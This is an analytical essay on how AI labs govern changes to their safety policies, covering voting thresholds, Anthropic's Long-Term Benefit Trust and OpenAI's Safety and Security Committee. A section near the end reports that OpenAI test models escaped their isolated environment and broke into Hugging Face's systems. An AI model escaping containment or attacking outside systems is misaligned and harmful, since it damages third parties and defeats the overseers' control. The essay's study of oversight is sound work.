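| Alike half of the time | Harmful | 66% | 51% | 38% |
| Alike half of the time | Good | 88% | 83% | 69% |
| Three always approve, four vote independently | Harmful | 97% | 82% | 48% |
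| Three always approve, four vote independently | Good | 99.8% | 97% | 82% |

With independent members, raising the threshold from four votes to five blocks another 29 of every 100 harmful proposals, but also another 11 of every 100 good ones. Going from five to six blocks another 26 harmful proposals and 28 good ones. If the two kinds of proposal are equally common, the fifth vote is worth requiring as long as the damage from a harmful change is at least 40% as large as the benefit from a good one. The sixth is worth requiring only if the damage is at least slightly larger than the benefit. That would favor five votes for rules about ordinary product quality. For rules about catastrophic risk, the damage could be far larger than the benefit, which is the best argument for six.

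The board's size and voting threshold matter only if members reach their own conclusions. If seven members always vote alike, they are no more of a check than one member would be, whatever the threshold. Even honest members will tend to make the same mistake if they hear the same briefing from the same executive, or defer to the only colleague who understands the tests. A lab can reduce the problem by having outside experts brief members separately, and by asking each member for a written view before they discuss a proposal.

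Boards sometimes split. Axon's ethics board divided 8 to 4, and six of the eleven decisions that the Oversight Board published together in April 2025 were by majority. Those disputes were largely about values, on which thoughtful people differ. But when a board judges whether a model can help someone make a pathogen, every member may be relying on the same test results from the lab, so their errors are likely to be more correlated.

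If three of the seven members approve whatever management proposes, a harmful loosening passes 48% of the time when six votes are required. That is worse than the 42% for seven independent members when five votes are required, but well below the 71% for seven independent members under a simple majority. A high threshold can therefore compensate for some bad appointments, but if management controls six of the seven seats, no threshold short of unanimity has any effect.

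The probabilities are invented, and a real lab would not propose changes at random. It would sound out the members first and revise the text until it had enough votes. The most useful effect of a higher threshold may be that management has to satisfy more skeptical members before any vote. Repeated proposals weaken the protection a threshold gives. If a harmful loosening of the policy goes to three separate votes at a threshold of six, and members judge it afresh each time, it has about a 40% chance of passing at least once. A rule against bringing back a rejected change for, say, six months would limit this risk.

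### A higher bar for loosening than for tightening

An asymmetric voting rule lets a simple majority tighten the policy but requires a supermajority to loosen it. On a board of seven, adding a safeguard might take four votes and removing one might take six. Requiring a supermajority for every amendment would make a weak policy as hard to change as a strong one. Loosening the policy takes more votes because a needless precaution wastes time and money, which the lab can usually recover, while a missing one could contribute to a disaster.

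The Oversight Board's bylaws make it easier to give the board more power than to take power away. Meta may amend the article on Meta's duties after consulting the board, if the individual managers consent. But if the amendment would remove an authority the board already has, two thirds of the members must also agree.

The rule has two weaknesses that a lab copying it should fix. First, consent must not be "unreasonably withheld", so any refusal by the board can be disputed as unreasonable. Second, the article that contains the two-thirds rule, like Anthropic's amendment clause, is not covered by its own protection. The individual managers may amend it after only consulting the board, although they would need Meta's consent to remove any of Meta's authority. Read literally, this lets trustees whom Meta selected delete the board's veto and then approve the change it had prevented. A lab could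 prevent this by requiring the same supermajority to amend the asymmetric rule as to loosen the policy.

Applying such a rule requires deciding which changes loosen the policy. A workable test is to count a change as a loosening if the new text would permit anything the old text forbade, whatever else the change does. Suppose a lab proposes to test its models every month instead of every six months, strengthen security against theft, and raise the threshold at which its safeguards against biological weapons apply. The package might well make the world safer on balance, but it would still count as a loosening because the lab could release some models without safeguards that the old policy required.

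The members could vote on the three parts separately, so that the monthly testing and the security measures need only a simple majority. This works when the parts are independent. If management replies that it can afford the stronger security only if the threshold moves, the members have to vote on the whole package under the higher requirement. That seems right, though it means that three of the seven members could block a good bargain even if the requirement is only five votes.

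The test also works only if the old text had a clear meaning, and a policy that merely forbids "unacceptable" risk doesn't have one. Someone other than management should decide whether a change to such a policy loosens it. One option is to let any two board members declare a change a loosening, which would trigger the higher threshold. Two stubborn members could abuse this power, but the damage would be limited because a change with broad support would still pass.

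An asymmetric rule makes requirements easier to add than to remove, so they tend to accumulate. Four members can add a requirement, but removing it takes five or six votes, even if it proves useless. After several years, the policy may contain many tests that most members no longer believe in but lack the votes to repeal. Expiry dates would help. A tightening that passed by a bare majority could lapse after a year unless the members renewed it, and the rule would have to specify that such a lapse does not count as a loosening.

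### Keeping supermajorities for what cannot be undone

Hastings-Woodhouse instead distinguishes decisions that a board can reverse from those it may not be able to. A simple majority would be enough to approve new evaluation techniques or changes to reporting requirements. Starting to use a newly trained model inside the project, or resuming training after a pause, would require a supermajority, so neither could go ahead if the board were divided. If a supermajority were required to block a plan instead, such as five of seven members, three supporters could carry it through.

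By this standard, most amendments to a safety policy look reversible, since whoever changed the text can change it back, but the lab's actions under the new text may not be. Once the lab has published a model's weights, it cannot recall the copies, so restoring the old threshold a month later would have no effect on that model.

In Hastings-Woodhouse's scheme this matters less, because the same board votes again before the dangerous step. It can allow a new test by a simple majority and still refuse, under the stricter rule, to let the project use a model that passed. A body that can only veto changes to the text has no second vote, so it would have to require a supermajority for any amendment that could lead to a step the lab cannot reverse. Routine changes, such as a new format for risk reports, could still pass easily, but the members would need to foresee how the lab would use each change.

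### The case against supermajorities

Safety policies are new and their subject changes quickly, so labs often need to correct them. Suppose a lab needs three good amendments in a year, and each passes with the probability given in the table for independent members. The chance that all three pass is 90% if a change needs four votes, 62% if it needs five, and 19% if it needs six. The lab can propose the failed amendments again, but until they pass it has to follow rules that it and most of the board members believe are mistaken. Staff who get used to working around a bad rule may also take the good ones less seriously.

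High thresholds also give small groups a lot of bargaining power. If a change needs six of seven votes, two members can block it. They might do so out of conviction, which is the purpose of the rule, but they might also hold out for something unrelated, such as money for a favorite research program, or because they dislike the chief executive. Publishing each member's vote and reasons makes such motives harder to hide, but the majority still can't override the block.

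The objection about accountability is the hardest to answer, because it gets stronger as a board becomes more independent. Members who choose their own successors, own no stock and cannot lose their seats over their decisions have very little reason to fear being wrong. Nobody elected them, and the people harmed by a mistaken veto or approval cannot vote them out. Caputo acknowledges a related problem with American independent agencies, which critics attack as unaccountable limits on an elected president, and considers democratic regulation better than anything a lab can build internally. Hastings-Woodhouse is also wary of concentrating power in a board, and would limit the board as far as possible to questions of technical safety.

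A lab could do the same by letting reviewers reject an amendment only because it increases catastrophic risk, and requiring them to explain in writing how. The Oversight Board already publishes reasons for its decisions, including those of dissenting members. Written reasons would not make reviewers answerable to voters, but outsiders could find any mistake behind a veto, and management could resubmit the amendment with the mistake corrected.

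## A trust that elects the directors: Anthropic

The trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust meet two of the conditions for independence, since they own no stock in the company and choose their own successors. But they influence changes to Anthropic's safety policy mostly through the directors they elect.

### From the trustees to the policy

The trust holds one share of Class T common stock, which carries the right to elect and remove certain directors. The trustees cannot sell the share or profit from it, according to HeadTopics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust*. They also cannot dismiss the chief executive themselves, according to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*

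Suppose management proposes to raise a capability threshold and the trustees object. On a board of seven with four trust-elected directors, the change fails if all four vote against it, but passes if one of them sides with the three other directors. The trustees can argue with that director but cannot give orders, because directors owe their duties to the company. According to *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (Fried and Reiter, 2026), a study by two legal scholars at Harvard, the trustees can also remove the director, apparently at any time and without giving a reason. But removal takes time and a willing replacement, and would probably cause a public row, and the new policy may already be in force by then. With a veto, the trustees could block the change without removing anyone.

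The Class T share carries some veto rights, but none over the safety policy. Anthropic needs the trust's consent to change the number of directors, unless it is adding seats and the trust elects at least half of them. Fried and Reiter also list a veto over changes to the company's stated public purpose. The trust is entitled only to five days' notice of certain major transactions.

Anthropic's charter also allowed a rule that certain matters needed the agreement of either five of the seven directors or one particular investor-elected director. An unpublished agreement with investors listed those matters. Fried and Reiter warned that the rule could leave the trust-elected majority with only the power to block decisions. That power is enough to resist a loosening of the safety policy. The rule would have been a more serious obstacle if the trustees had wanted their directors to do something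 management opposed, such as replacing the chief executive. The charter that Anthropic adopted in September 2026 no longer contains the rule, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, though the investors' agreement may still give that director special powers.

### How the trust came to choose a majority

Anthropic wrote an early version of the trust into its first investment documents in 2021 and set up the present one in 2023. The trust was to elect one of five directors at first, then two, then three, as time passed or the company raised money. Anthropic said it chose this gradual approach so that it could correct an experimental design, and because it thought a young company often works best with few people to satisfy, while checks become more important as its effects on society grow.

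According to the AI Lab Watch blog post *Anthropic’s Certificate of Incorporation*, the last step was due by May 2027 but came in November 2024 because Anthropic raised money so quickly. The trust had planned to elect its first director in September 2023, but Anthropic did not announce the choice, Jay Kreps of the software company Confluent, until May 2024.

Directors chosen by the trust became a majority of the board when Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis, joined it. *The trust*, an anonymous web page, dates his appointment to April 14, 2026, about 17 months after the trust gained the right to choose a majority. The February 2026 rewrite of the safety policy, Anthropic's largest revision, took effect seven weeks before he joined, so the trustees had not yet filled enough seats for their directors to stop it.

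By then the board had seven seats, four of which belonged to the trust. Accounts differ on who held the fourth. Fried and Reiter, writing in the spring, counted Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and one of its founders, among the trust's directors, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official, among those elected by common stockholders. In October, loops listed Liddell among the trust's directors and Amodei among the stockholders'. If Fried and Reiter were right, the trust's majority included a member of the management it was supposed to check.

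Kreps was no longer on loops's list, and one of the board seats filled by the trust was vacant. That left three trust-elected directors and three others, with the chief executive able to break ties. If the trust-elected directors had opposed loosening the safety policy and the other three had supported it, the change would have passed. The trustees could give trust-elected directors a majority by filling the vacant seat.

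### The trustees

Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees after a year-long search. They were Jason Matheny of the RAND Corporation, Kanika Bahl of the charity Evidence Action, Neil Buddy Shah of the Clinton Health Access Initiative, Paul Christiano of the Alignment Research Center, and Zach Robinson of Effective Ventures US. Matheny left within months and Christiano in April 2024. The AI Lab Watch post complained that the trust had replaced neither of them.

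By January 2026 the trust had three members. Shah, the only one left of the original five, served with Richard Fontaine of the Center for a New American Security and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of the California Supreme Court. Anthropic issued five versions of its safety policy between February and July, when these three were the trustees to be consulted. Anthropic (2026) announced the appointment of Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the Federal Reserve, on July 9, one day after the fifth version took effect. Chris Stubbs, a Harvard astrophysicist, joined in October, as Kahn (2026) reported in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*. If nobody has left since, the trust has its full five members.

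They are distinguished, and Bernanke ran the Federal Reserve, whose independence politicians often resent. But none of them is known mainly for AI safety research, as Christiano was. They would need expert help to judge, for example, whether a new definition of the threshold for automated AI research is looser than the old one.

The trustees do have a right to information. Morley, Berger and Simmerman, the lawyers who drafted the trust, wrote in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* that trustees may request any information or resources reasonably appropriate to the trust's purpose. The company may refuse for certain reasons, such as protecting customers' confidential information or avoiding a clearly unreasonable expense. This is more generous than Meta's rule for its Oversight Board. It also seems to let the trustees ask for their own staff.

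Trustees serve one-year terms, and the serving trustees elect their successors after consulting Anthropic's directors and chief executive. Management therefore cannot remove a critic by waiting for the term to end, but a trustee who is often in the minority depends on the other trustees for reappointment. When the trust had three members, two could presumably have replaced the third within a year.

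### What the safety policy lets the trust do

The policy also gives the trust some powers that do not depend on the directors. The table lists those in the July 2026 version.

| Subject | The trust's role | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Risk report that relies heavily on the risks competitors already pose | Must approve it, as must the board | Does not apply to other risk reports |
| Outside review of a risk report | Can require a public or private review of all or part of it | The reviewers' conclusions do not bind Anthropic |
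| Redactions | Can find that the public version leaves out too much, which makes a full outside review compulsory | Applies only if the report covers a model past the threshold for automated AI research |
| Outside reviewers | Must approve the choice | Anthropic selects the candidates |
| Information | Receives regular briefings, each risk report, and the internal feedback on it | Ordinary reports arrive after management has approved them |
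| Changes to the policy | Must be consulted | The board decides |

The trust's strongest power is to approve certain risk reports, because Anthropic cannot rely on such a report to go ahead if the trustees refuse. But this power applies only when the comparison with competitors plays "a major role" in the decision, and the policy does not specify who determines that. Since Anthropic's staff write the report, they could base the case on other arguments, perhaps sincerely, and the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer could then approve it without the trust.

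The trustees may also have to vote before they have read the outside review. Anthropic sends a report to the reviewers within a week of sending it to the board and the trust, and asks for comments within 30 days. It would like the reviewers to finish before the vote but does not yet require it. The trustees could refuse to vote until the review arrived, though management would probably press them not to if a launch were waiting.

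All of these powers, like the duty to consult the trustees, are in the policy, so the board could remove them without the trustees' consent. The right to elect directors is more secure because it is in the company's charter.

### The stockholder override

A large enough supermajority of stockholders can change the trust or end its powers without the trustees' consent. Anthropic calls this a "failsafe". The company argued in 2023 that people rarely get such a structure right on the first try, so there had to be a way to correct it, but not one so easy that stockholders could undo the trust when the stakes were high. It expected most changes to have the trustees' agreement.

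The AI Lab Watch post quoted the thresholds from Anthropic's charter. The charter set out two routes, and both became harder in November 2025, a year after the trust gained the right to elect a majority of the board.

| Votes needed to change the trust's rights | Until November 2025 | From November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| **First route:** all voting stock counted together, without the trust's share | 75% | 85% |
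| **Second route:** each of these groups separately | | |
| Founders' voting common stock | More than 50% | 75% |
| Series A preferred stock, held by the earliest outside investors | More than 50% | 50% |
| Other voting preferred stock | More than 50% | 75% |

Holders of just over 25% of the votes could block the first route at a 75% threshold, and just over 15% is enough at 85%. But to protect the trust, its supporters would also have to block the second route, by withholding enough votes in any one of the three groups. If the seven founders had equal amounts of voting common stock, any two of them could do this, because the remaining five would have about 71% of that stock and the route required 75%.

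The charter also required the consent of 75% of the directors, which means six on a board of seven. If the trust had elected four of the seven, at least three of those four would have had to agree to any charter change that weakened the trust. That is strong protection against a change to the charter, but the trust also has its own founding agreement, which Anthropic has not published. Stockholders might be able to use that agreement to end the trust without the directors' consent.

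This may now be the only route. According to loops, the September 2026 charter gave stockholders no way to override the trust, and the trust's special share could be converted into ordinary stock only with the trust's consent. The override would then have to be in the trust agreement. Morley and colleagues wrote in 2023 that the charter, the trust agreement and related contracts all used the same amendment procedures, so the agreement may well contain the 85% threshold. But Fried and Reiter wrote in May 2026 that Anthropic does not reveal the figure, and outsiders cannot check whether the company has changed it since the older charter.

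### What the stock market listing changed

Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026. Before the sale, it created Founder LLC to hold a single share with 50.1% of the votes on general stockholder matters. A majority of the seven founders decides how to cast those votes, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*, so any four founders can outvote all the other stockholders combined. The trust's share has no vote on these general matters. Issuing more stock does not reduce the founders' or the trust's voting power, as UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights through Founder LLC* reported from the prospectus.

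The founders also have ordinary shares. According to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, these give each of the seven about 1.6% of the total vote after the offering, or roughly 11% combined. Adding Founder LLC's share brings the total to about 61%, which leaves about 39% for everyone else.

If ending the trust still takes 85% of all votes and Founder LLC's share counts, Founder LLC could block an attempt by itself, even if every outside investor supported it. If all seven founders wanted to end the trust, they would need another 24 percentage points, or about three fifths of the votes held by others. Under these assumptions, the listing would have made the trust much safer from investors but more dependent on the founders, several of whom run the company. The safety policy is most at risk when management and investors want the same loosening, and together they might have enough votes to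 end the trust.

The listing also changed the board, on which the trust previously had four seats of its own. HeadTopics reports that the trust now elects three directors, while other stockholders, among whom the founders have a majority, elect three more. The trust nominates the seventh, but the board's nominating committee, which the founders were likely to control, must consent to that person's appointment or removal. The Standard reported that Daniela Amodei, an Anthropic executive, is on the committee. She can be a member because the trust's power over the board makes Anthropic a "controlled company" under the stock exchange's rules, so its nominating committee doesn't have to be independent.

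The trustees can therefore fill three of the seven seats as they like, but they need a fourth vote to stop a change to the safety policy. That vote would have to come from the seventh director, who had to be acceptable to the founders' side and whom the trustees cannot remove without that side's agreement. That director may well be a sensible judge, but the trust's majority on a disputed change is less certain than it appears from the seat count. If the seventh seat were empty, the board would be left at three against three, and if the chief executive can still break ties, management would have little reason to hurry to fill the seat.

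Once most of the founders have left and their special share no longer exists, directors will serve staggered three-year terms, with about a third of the seats up for election each year. Stockholders would then need more than one election to replace most of the directors they choose. Anthropic has also planned for someone outside the trust obtaining the Class T share, in which case the directors would still have to follow the provisions on the company's public purpose.

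### Guardians who do too much or too little

Most legal scholars who doubt bodies like the trust expect them to do too little, because a company that needs investors' money will find ways around people who obstruct it. Fried and Reiter accept that this can happen but worry more that such bodies will do too much. They call people such as the trustees "guardians" and argue that guardians who answer to nobody may harm both investors and their own cause.

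Their main example is the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's. When Unilever bought it in 2000, it agreed to an independent board that could overrule Unilever to protect the brand's social mission. For about twenty years the board and Unilever settled their disagreements in private. In 2021 the board announced, against Unilever's wishes, that Ben & Jerry's would not renew the license of the company that sold its ice cream in Israel. Boycotts and lawsuits followed, and several American states sold Unilever securities. In 2022 Unilever gave the Israeli company what it needed to keep selling the ice cream permanently, which the board had tried to prevent.

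The other example is the OpenAI board's attempt to dismiss the company's chief executive in 2023. Fried and Reiter think Anthropic has the better design because its stockholders can remove the guardians. Fried told Fortune that he expects guardians to back off if investors strongly object to their plans (Gioino, 2026, *Harvard Law*). He acknowledged that nobody has yet tested this at Anthropic.

Two failures are not much evidence about a kind of institution, and a dispute over ice cream sales in Israel has little in common with a decision about biological weapons safeguards. Fried has also been an expert witness in an arbitration connected to one of the disputes. Still, the Ben & Jerry's example suggests that guardians who win a vote can lose what they were trying to protect if the company can work around them. A lab has more ways to do this than an ice cream maker. For instance, its researchers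 can leave and continue the same work elsewhere.

Fried and Reiter argue that the override would do little harm in a real emergency. If humanity were plainly in danger, most investors would not want to remove the people trying to prevent a disaster, and those who did might fear public anger or government intervention. Fried and Reiter expect stockholders to use the override mainly when the trust's directors seem unreasonable.

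This is plausible for an obvious emergency, but few disputes over a safety policy will look like one. Suppose the trustees want to keep a rule that delays a model by three months, on evidence that suggests a 2% chance of a catastrophe. Investors and many experts could honestly think that unreasonable. The override may then affect the policy without a vote, because trustees who expect to lose their powers might accept a looser rule they would otherwise resist. Fried and Reiter concede that the override makes guardians more likely to do too little.

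They also expected new funding or a stock market listing to dilute the founders' stakes and make it harder for them to protect the trust, but the special share did the opposite. Fortune's June headline, that Anthropic was about to sell "a safety mission Wall Street can veto", no longer fits well if the founders' votes count towards the override.

### What outsiders can and cannot see

The criticism that Anthropic could most easily answer is that the trust agreement is secret. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, an earlier AI Lab Watch post, complained that the company had not shown that the trust could do anything stockholders disliked. After reading the charter and looking into who held the stock, the blog's author tentatively concluded that the override thresholds were reasonable, but still wanted to see the trust agreement.

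Anthropic has responded to doubts about the design by calling the trust an experiment. In 2023 it wrote that it was not yet ready to recommend the structure to others. It did not expect the trustees to intervene in ordinary business, and thought they would be most useful in extreme events and on long-range questions, such as whether the company's leaders have reason to assess catastrophic risks carefully before racing to market. That is a fair answer to anyone who expected the trustees to manage the company, but it does not explain why they took 17 months to fill a majority of the board after gaining the right to do so. Finding good directors is slow, and there may have been sound reasons to wait, but the power offered little protection while it went unused.

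There are some signs that the trustees have influence. They have put people on the board who have run large companies and presumably do not need the job. If loops's list is right, the trust chose both members of the board's safety and risk committee, Narasimhan and Liddell. In April 2026, Anthropic also gave the trustees the right to approve outside reviewers. But an objection to a policy change would probably stay private, whether management dropped the change or ignored the objection.

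The rule against financial interests also applies only to the trustees, not to the directors who vote on the safety policy. In its 2023 account of the trust, Anthropic listed paying directors in stock as one way ordinary companies align them with stockholders' interests. Reed Hastings, the co-founder of Netflix and one of the trust's directors, has 9,410 Anthropic shares through stock awards, according to Financial Express. A charitable fund he set up was also interested in buying up to $300 million of stock in the offering. The awards are probably a small part of his fortune, and the fund's money is for charity.

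In 2024 AI Lab Watch suggested that Anthropic could answer some of these doubts without publishing everything. It could let a trusted outsider read the trust agreement in confidence and report whether it raised serious concerns, and it could promise to announce major changes to the trust promptly. For the safety policy, the most useful facts would be the current threshold for an override, whether Founder LLC's votes count towards it, and whether the directors must also agree.

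## A nonprofit committee that can halt releases: OpenAI

OpenAI's nonprofit parent, the OpenAI Foundation, appoints all of OpenAI's directors, whereas Anthropic's trustees elect only some of Anthropic's. The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) also has a general power to halt releases, which Anthropic's trustees lack. A contract that OpenAI has not published determines whether the committee must also approve changes to OpenAI's safety policy, the Preparedness Framework.

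### How the Foundation controls the company

OpenAI's leaders first proposed a restructuring that would have ended the nonprofit's oversight of the business. They changed the plan after the attorneys general of Delaware and California, who protect the public's interest in charities, intervened. Since October 2025 the business has been a public benefit corporation called OpenAI Group, which the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation controls.

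Both attorneys general obtained commitments before agreeing not to oppose the new structure. The California Attorney General (2025) signed a memorandum of understanding with OpenAI. Delaware issued a statement of no objection, and the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists its main terms. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025), from a coalition of critics, called the outcome a substantial improvement on the first proposal but still contrary to OpenAI's charitable mission.

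The Foundation controls the company through a special class of shares, the Class N stock, which carries the "sole power and authority" to appoint directors and also the power to remove them. The memorandum applies the word "sole" only to appointments, so others may also be able to remove a director, but only the Foundation could choose the replacement. The Foundation's ordinary stake matters much less for control. It was about 26% of the company, worth $130 billion, according to Route Fifty's *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025), and Microsoft, employees and other investors held the rest.

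The company also needs the Foundation's written approval to change its stated mission, amend its corporate governance guidelines, sell itself or its material assets, issue more Class N stock, create new stock with a vote on directors (with some exceptions), or change its charter or bylaws in ways that particularly harm the Class N holder. Changes to the Preparedness Framework are not on this list.

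### The committee and its power over releases

OpenAI set up its safety committee in 2024. Peters reported in *OpenAI is launching an 'independent' safety board* that the company made it an independent committee of the board that September, with authority to delay launches. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, left the committee the same year. Its chair is Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University. According to The Independent's *Who is Zico Kolter?*, the committee consisted in November 2025 of Kolter and three others who also sat on the company's board. One of the three was Paul Nakasone, a former head of US Cyber Command.

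Under the October 2025 agreements, the committee belongs to the Foundation, and its chair cannot be a director of the company. The chair can still attend every meeting of the company's board and its committees, and so hears about plans early without voting on them. The chair also receives the information directors regularly get and anything else they receive about safety.

The committee can require safeguards, "up to and including halting the release of models or AI systems", even where OpenAI's risk thresholds would permit the release. Changing the thresholds therefore does not remove the committee's power to stop a model. If OpenAI raised its threshold for biological weapons and a new model fell just below it, the committee could still halt the release, or allow it only with the safeguards that the old threshold would have required. But it would have to do so again at every launch, whereas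 a single veto of the policy change would keep the old threshold in place for all of them.

A power over releases also takes effect late in a model's development. A lab may train a model and use it internally for months before launching it, and some of the worst accidents could happen in that period. The memorandum lets the committee require safeguards without restricting them to released models, so the committee may also be able to order changes to training or testing, although halting a release is the only example in the text.

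### Whether the committee must approve policy changes

Neither the memorandum nor Delaware's announcement mentions the Preparedness Framework by name. In its most relevant passage, the memorandum says that a contract between the Foundation and the company is to give the committee "an effective approval right" over company "actions relating to safety and security". It explains those actions by referring to the committee's existing job of "overseeing and reviewing the safety and security processes and practices" of OpenAI in developing and deploying models.

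On an ordinary reading, this covers a rewrite of the framework. The framework sets out how OpenAI tests models and what safeguards they need, so it would naturally count as a safety process, and adopting a new version is an action by the company. If the committee can approve or refuse such actions, it has a veto over the safety policy.

But the approval right must also be "consistent with current practice", meaning practice before the restructuring, which OpenAI has not described. Under the framework, an internal advisory group recommends changes and the committee oversees safety decisions. If the committee was only briefed on the last version, in April 2025, OpenAI could argue that the new right goes no further. The word "effective" is also ambiguous, since it could mean that the right has real force, or that the committee has no formal vote but can block decisions in practice. And where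 the memorandum protects a particular document, such as the corporate governance guidelines, it names that document.

Delaware's announcement calls the committee a "critical decision maker" and lists its authority to oversee, review and require safeguards, but it does not list the approval right. A later report by Not For Private Gain (2026), which cites the full Delaware statement, attributes the approval right to both states' agreements.

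| Power | Who holds it | Does it cover a change to the Preparedness Framework? |
|---|---|---|
| Appoint and remove the company's directors | Foundation board | Only indirectly, by changing who runs the company |
| Written approval of six kinds of corporate decision | Foundation board | Not listed |
| Oversee and review safety processes and practices | SSC | Yes, but oversight does not require consent |
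| "Effective approval right" over safety and security actions | SSC | Possibly; the contract is unpublished |
| Require safeguards or halt a release | SSC | No, but it can stop a model that the new text would allow |

The committee's power over releases and safeguards is therefore explicit. It plausibly also has a veto over policy changes, but nobody outside OpenAI can confirm this. If the contract covers the framework, the committee has a stronger position on policy changes than Anthropic's trust, which the board only has to consult. If it doesn't, management may be able to rewrite the framework over the committee's objection. OpenAI has been rewriting the framework since August 2026, and outsiders cannot tell whether the new version needs the committee's consent.

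OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, describes the committee's role in decisions about risk as oversight, a term that fits a committee with or without a veto.

The written consent of September 15, 2024, in which the nonprofit's board set out the committee's authority, would also help to settle the matter. So would the agreement on what staff and resources the company must provide to the Foundation. Not For Private Gain reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had revealed nothing about the approval right, including whether it was still in place.

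The California attorney general should know more than the public does, because OpenAI must promptly provide the contract and any material amendments. The Foundation must also give advance notice of material changes to the committee's authority. Neither duty requires the attorney general's consent. Since the nonprofit's board gave the committee its authority, the board could presumably narrow it after giving notice. The committee is more exposed to a vote of its parent board than to founders and other stockholders, who are the danger to the trust at Anthropic.

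### Directors who may consider only the mission

On safety and security issues, OpenAI's directors have a stricter duty than directors of a public benefit corporation normally do. The company's charter requires them to "consider only the Mission" and not "the pecuniary interests of stockholders or any other interest". The same rule covers members of the SSC when they act for the committee.

Suppose OpenAI could add a safeguard by delaying a model for three months, at a cost of $3 billion in revenue. Anthropic's directors, in the same position, could weigh the lost money against their company's purpose. The rule bars OpenAI's directors from counting the loss to stockholders, but they can still consider how the loss would affect the mission, which is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AI with broadly human-level abilities) benefits all of humanity. A director could argue, perhaps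 correctly, that having $3 billion less for research would let a less careful rival get ahead, which would be bad for humanity.

The rule should still have some effect. A cautious director can cite it when a colleague mentions the share price, and a record of that discussion would be awkward to explain later. The rule also protects directors who accept a large loss for safety, since stockholders cannot easily complain that the board ignored their interests when the charter required it to.

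The scope of the duty is less clear because OpenAI has not explained what it counts as a safety and security issue, as Not For Private Gain noted. A vote to loosen the Preparedness Framework would surely qualify, but cutting a safety team's budget or setting a launch date that leaves two weeks for testing might look like ordinary business. Whoever classifies the decision therefore determines whether the directors may consider profit.

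The rule also binds directors rather than employees, so it does not clearly cover executives who approve a change to the framework without a board vote. Not For Private Gain rated OpenAI "potentially noncompliant" with the rule because of its recent safety incidents. That inference seems weak, because an incident can result from staff misjudging a risk and does not by itself show that directors put profits first.

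Some critics worry that the mission has become weaker. Mint's *OpenAI has deleted the word 'safely' from its mission* reported that the mission statement in a tax filing released in November 2025 omitted the word. But the memorandum defines the mission by the nonprofit's certificate of incorporation, so a shorter statement on a tax form should not change what directors must consider. Delaware's announcement still described the mission as including the technology's "safe development and distribution".

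### The committee's record on releases

When the restructuring went through, there was no public evidence that the committee had ever stopped anything. A critic named Weissman told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory" because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. A few days later, Kolter declined to say whether the committee had halted or altered a release, because its proceedings were confidential.

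Kolter said more in May 2026, when he testified in *Musk v. Altman*, OpenAI co-founder Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company. According to the transcript quoted by Not For Private Gain, he recalled "two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models". He said that on many other occasions the committee had asked for more information before its final review, which delayed the model. He also testified that the company had not pushed back.

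This sworn testimony is the best evidence that the committee does more than receive briefings, and it answers part of Weissman's criticism. But Kolter did not say which models were involved, how long the delays lasted, or whether the safeguards changed as a result. A one-week delay to finish a report would be much less significant than a three-month delay to repair a serious weakness.

The lack of pushback is also hard to interpret. Management may respect the committee, or the committee may have asked only for delays that management could easily accept. Kolter spoke of requesting delays, although the memorandum lets the committee require them. As far as the public knows, the committee has never had to overrule a chief executive who refused a delay. The two requests also did not concern a change to the safety policy.

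OpenAI has announced other delays as its own decisions. In September 2026 it held back a model called GPT-6.1 Astra and paused training of its most advanced models. Beaumont (2026) reports in *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns* that the company's researchers had raised the concerns, and that its head of safety systems said the model "didn’t quite meet the bar". Nothing in Beaumont's account suggests that the committee was involved, though it may have been, so this delay cannot count as part of the committee's record.

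### Oversight before and after the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had escaped their isolated environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts open-source AI models. Metz and Stone reported in *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack* that an unreleased model carried out most of the attack. The committee's best-known power, to halt a release, was therefore of no use.

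The committee oversees safety practices in developing models as well as launching them, so its wider job did cover what went wrong. OpenAI's staff made the important decisions weeks before the disclosure. A team noticed in late May that models were reaching the open internet. In late June, according to Not For Private Gain, staff responding to suspicious activity linked it to the tests but advised that stopping the tests "was not required". OpenAI later acknowledged that some early signals could have led it to respond sooner.

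It is unknown whether anyone told the committee about these signals. If nobody did, the committee had no chance to intervene, but if it was told and let the tests continue, its judgment was at fault. The two problems would call for different remedies, and OpenAI could clear up which one occurred by publishing when it briefed the committee.

The committee's known role began after the incident. On July 21 OpenAI (2026) announced a review with outside advisers and "with oversight from the Safety and Security Committee". A spokesperson repeated this to Fortune (2026) and promised a technical report, which the company published in August. OpenAI was also regularly briefing the committee on stricter controls and their effects, according to SecurityBrief, and accepted that those controls would slow its research. This work is useful, but a committee that is briefed on a response may have little influence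 over it.

The incident also shows that approval rights work only if staff recognize that they are making a decision that needs approval. Staff know that launching a model is a major decision, but they may not think of letting a test run for another day as a decision. A committee overseeing development would therefore need a list of events that staff must report promptly, such as a model gaining access to a system it was supposed to have no contact with. OpenAI may have such a list, but the safeguards in the October 2025 agreements did not include one.

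### Overlapping boards

In September 2026 Not For Private Gain counted ten directors on the Foundation's board, and all of them except Kolter also sat on the company's board. After Paul Christiano joined the Foundation's board that month, two of its eleven directors did not sit on the company's board. If the Foundation's board decides by simple majority, six votes are enough, so Kolter and Christiano would need the support of four of the nine directors who serve on both boards.

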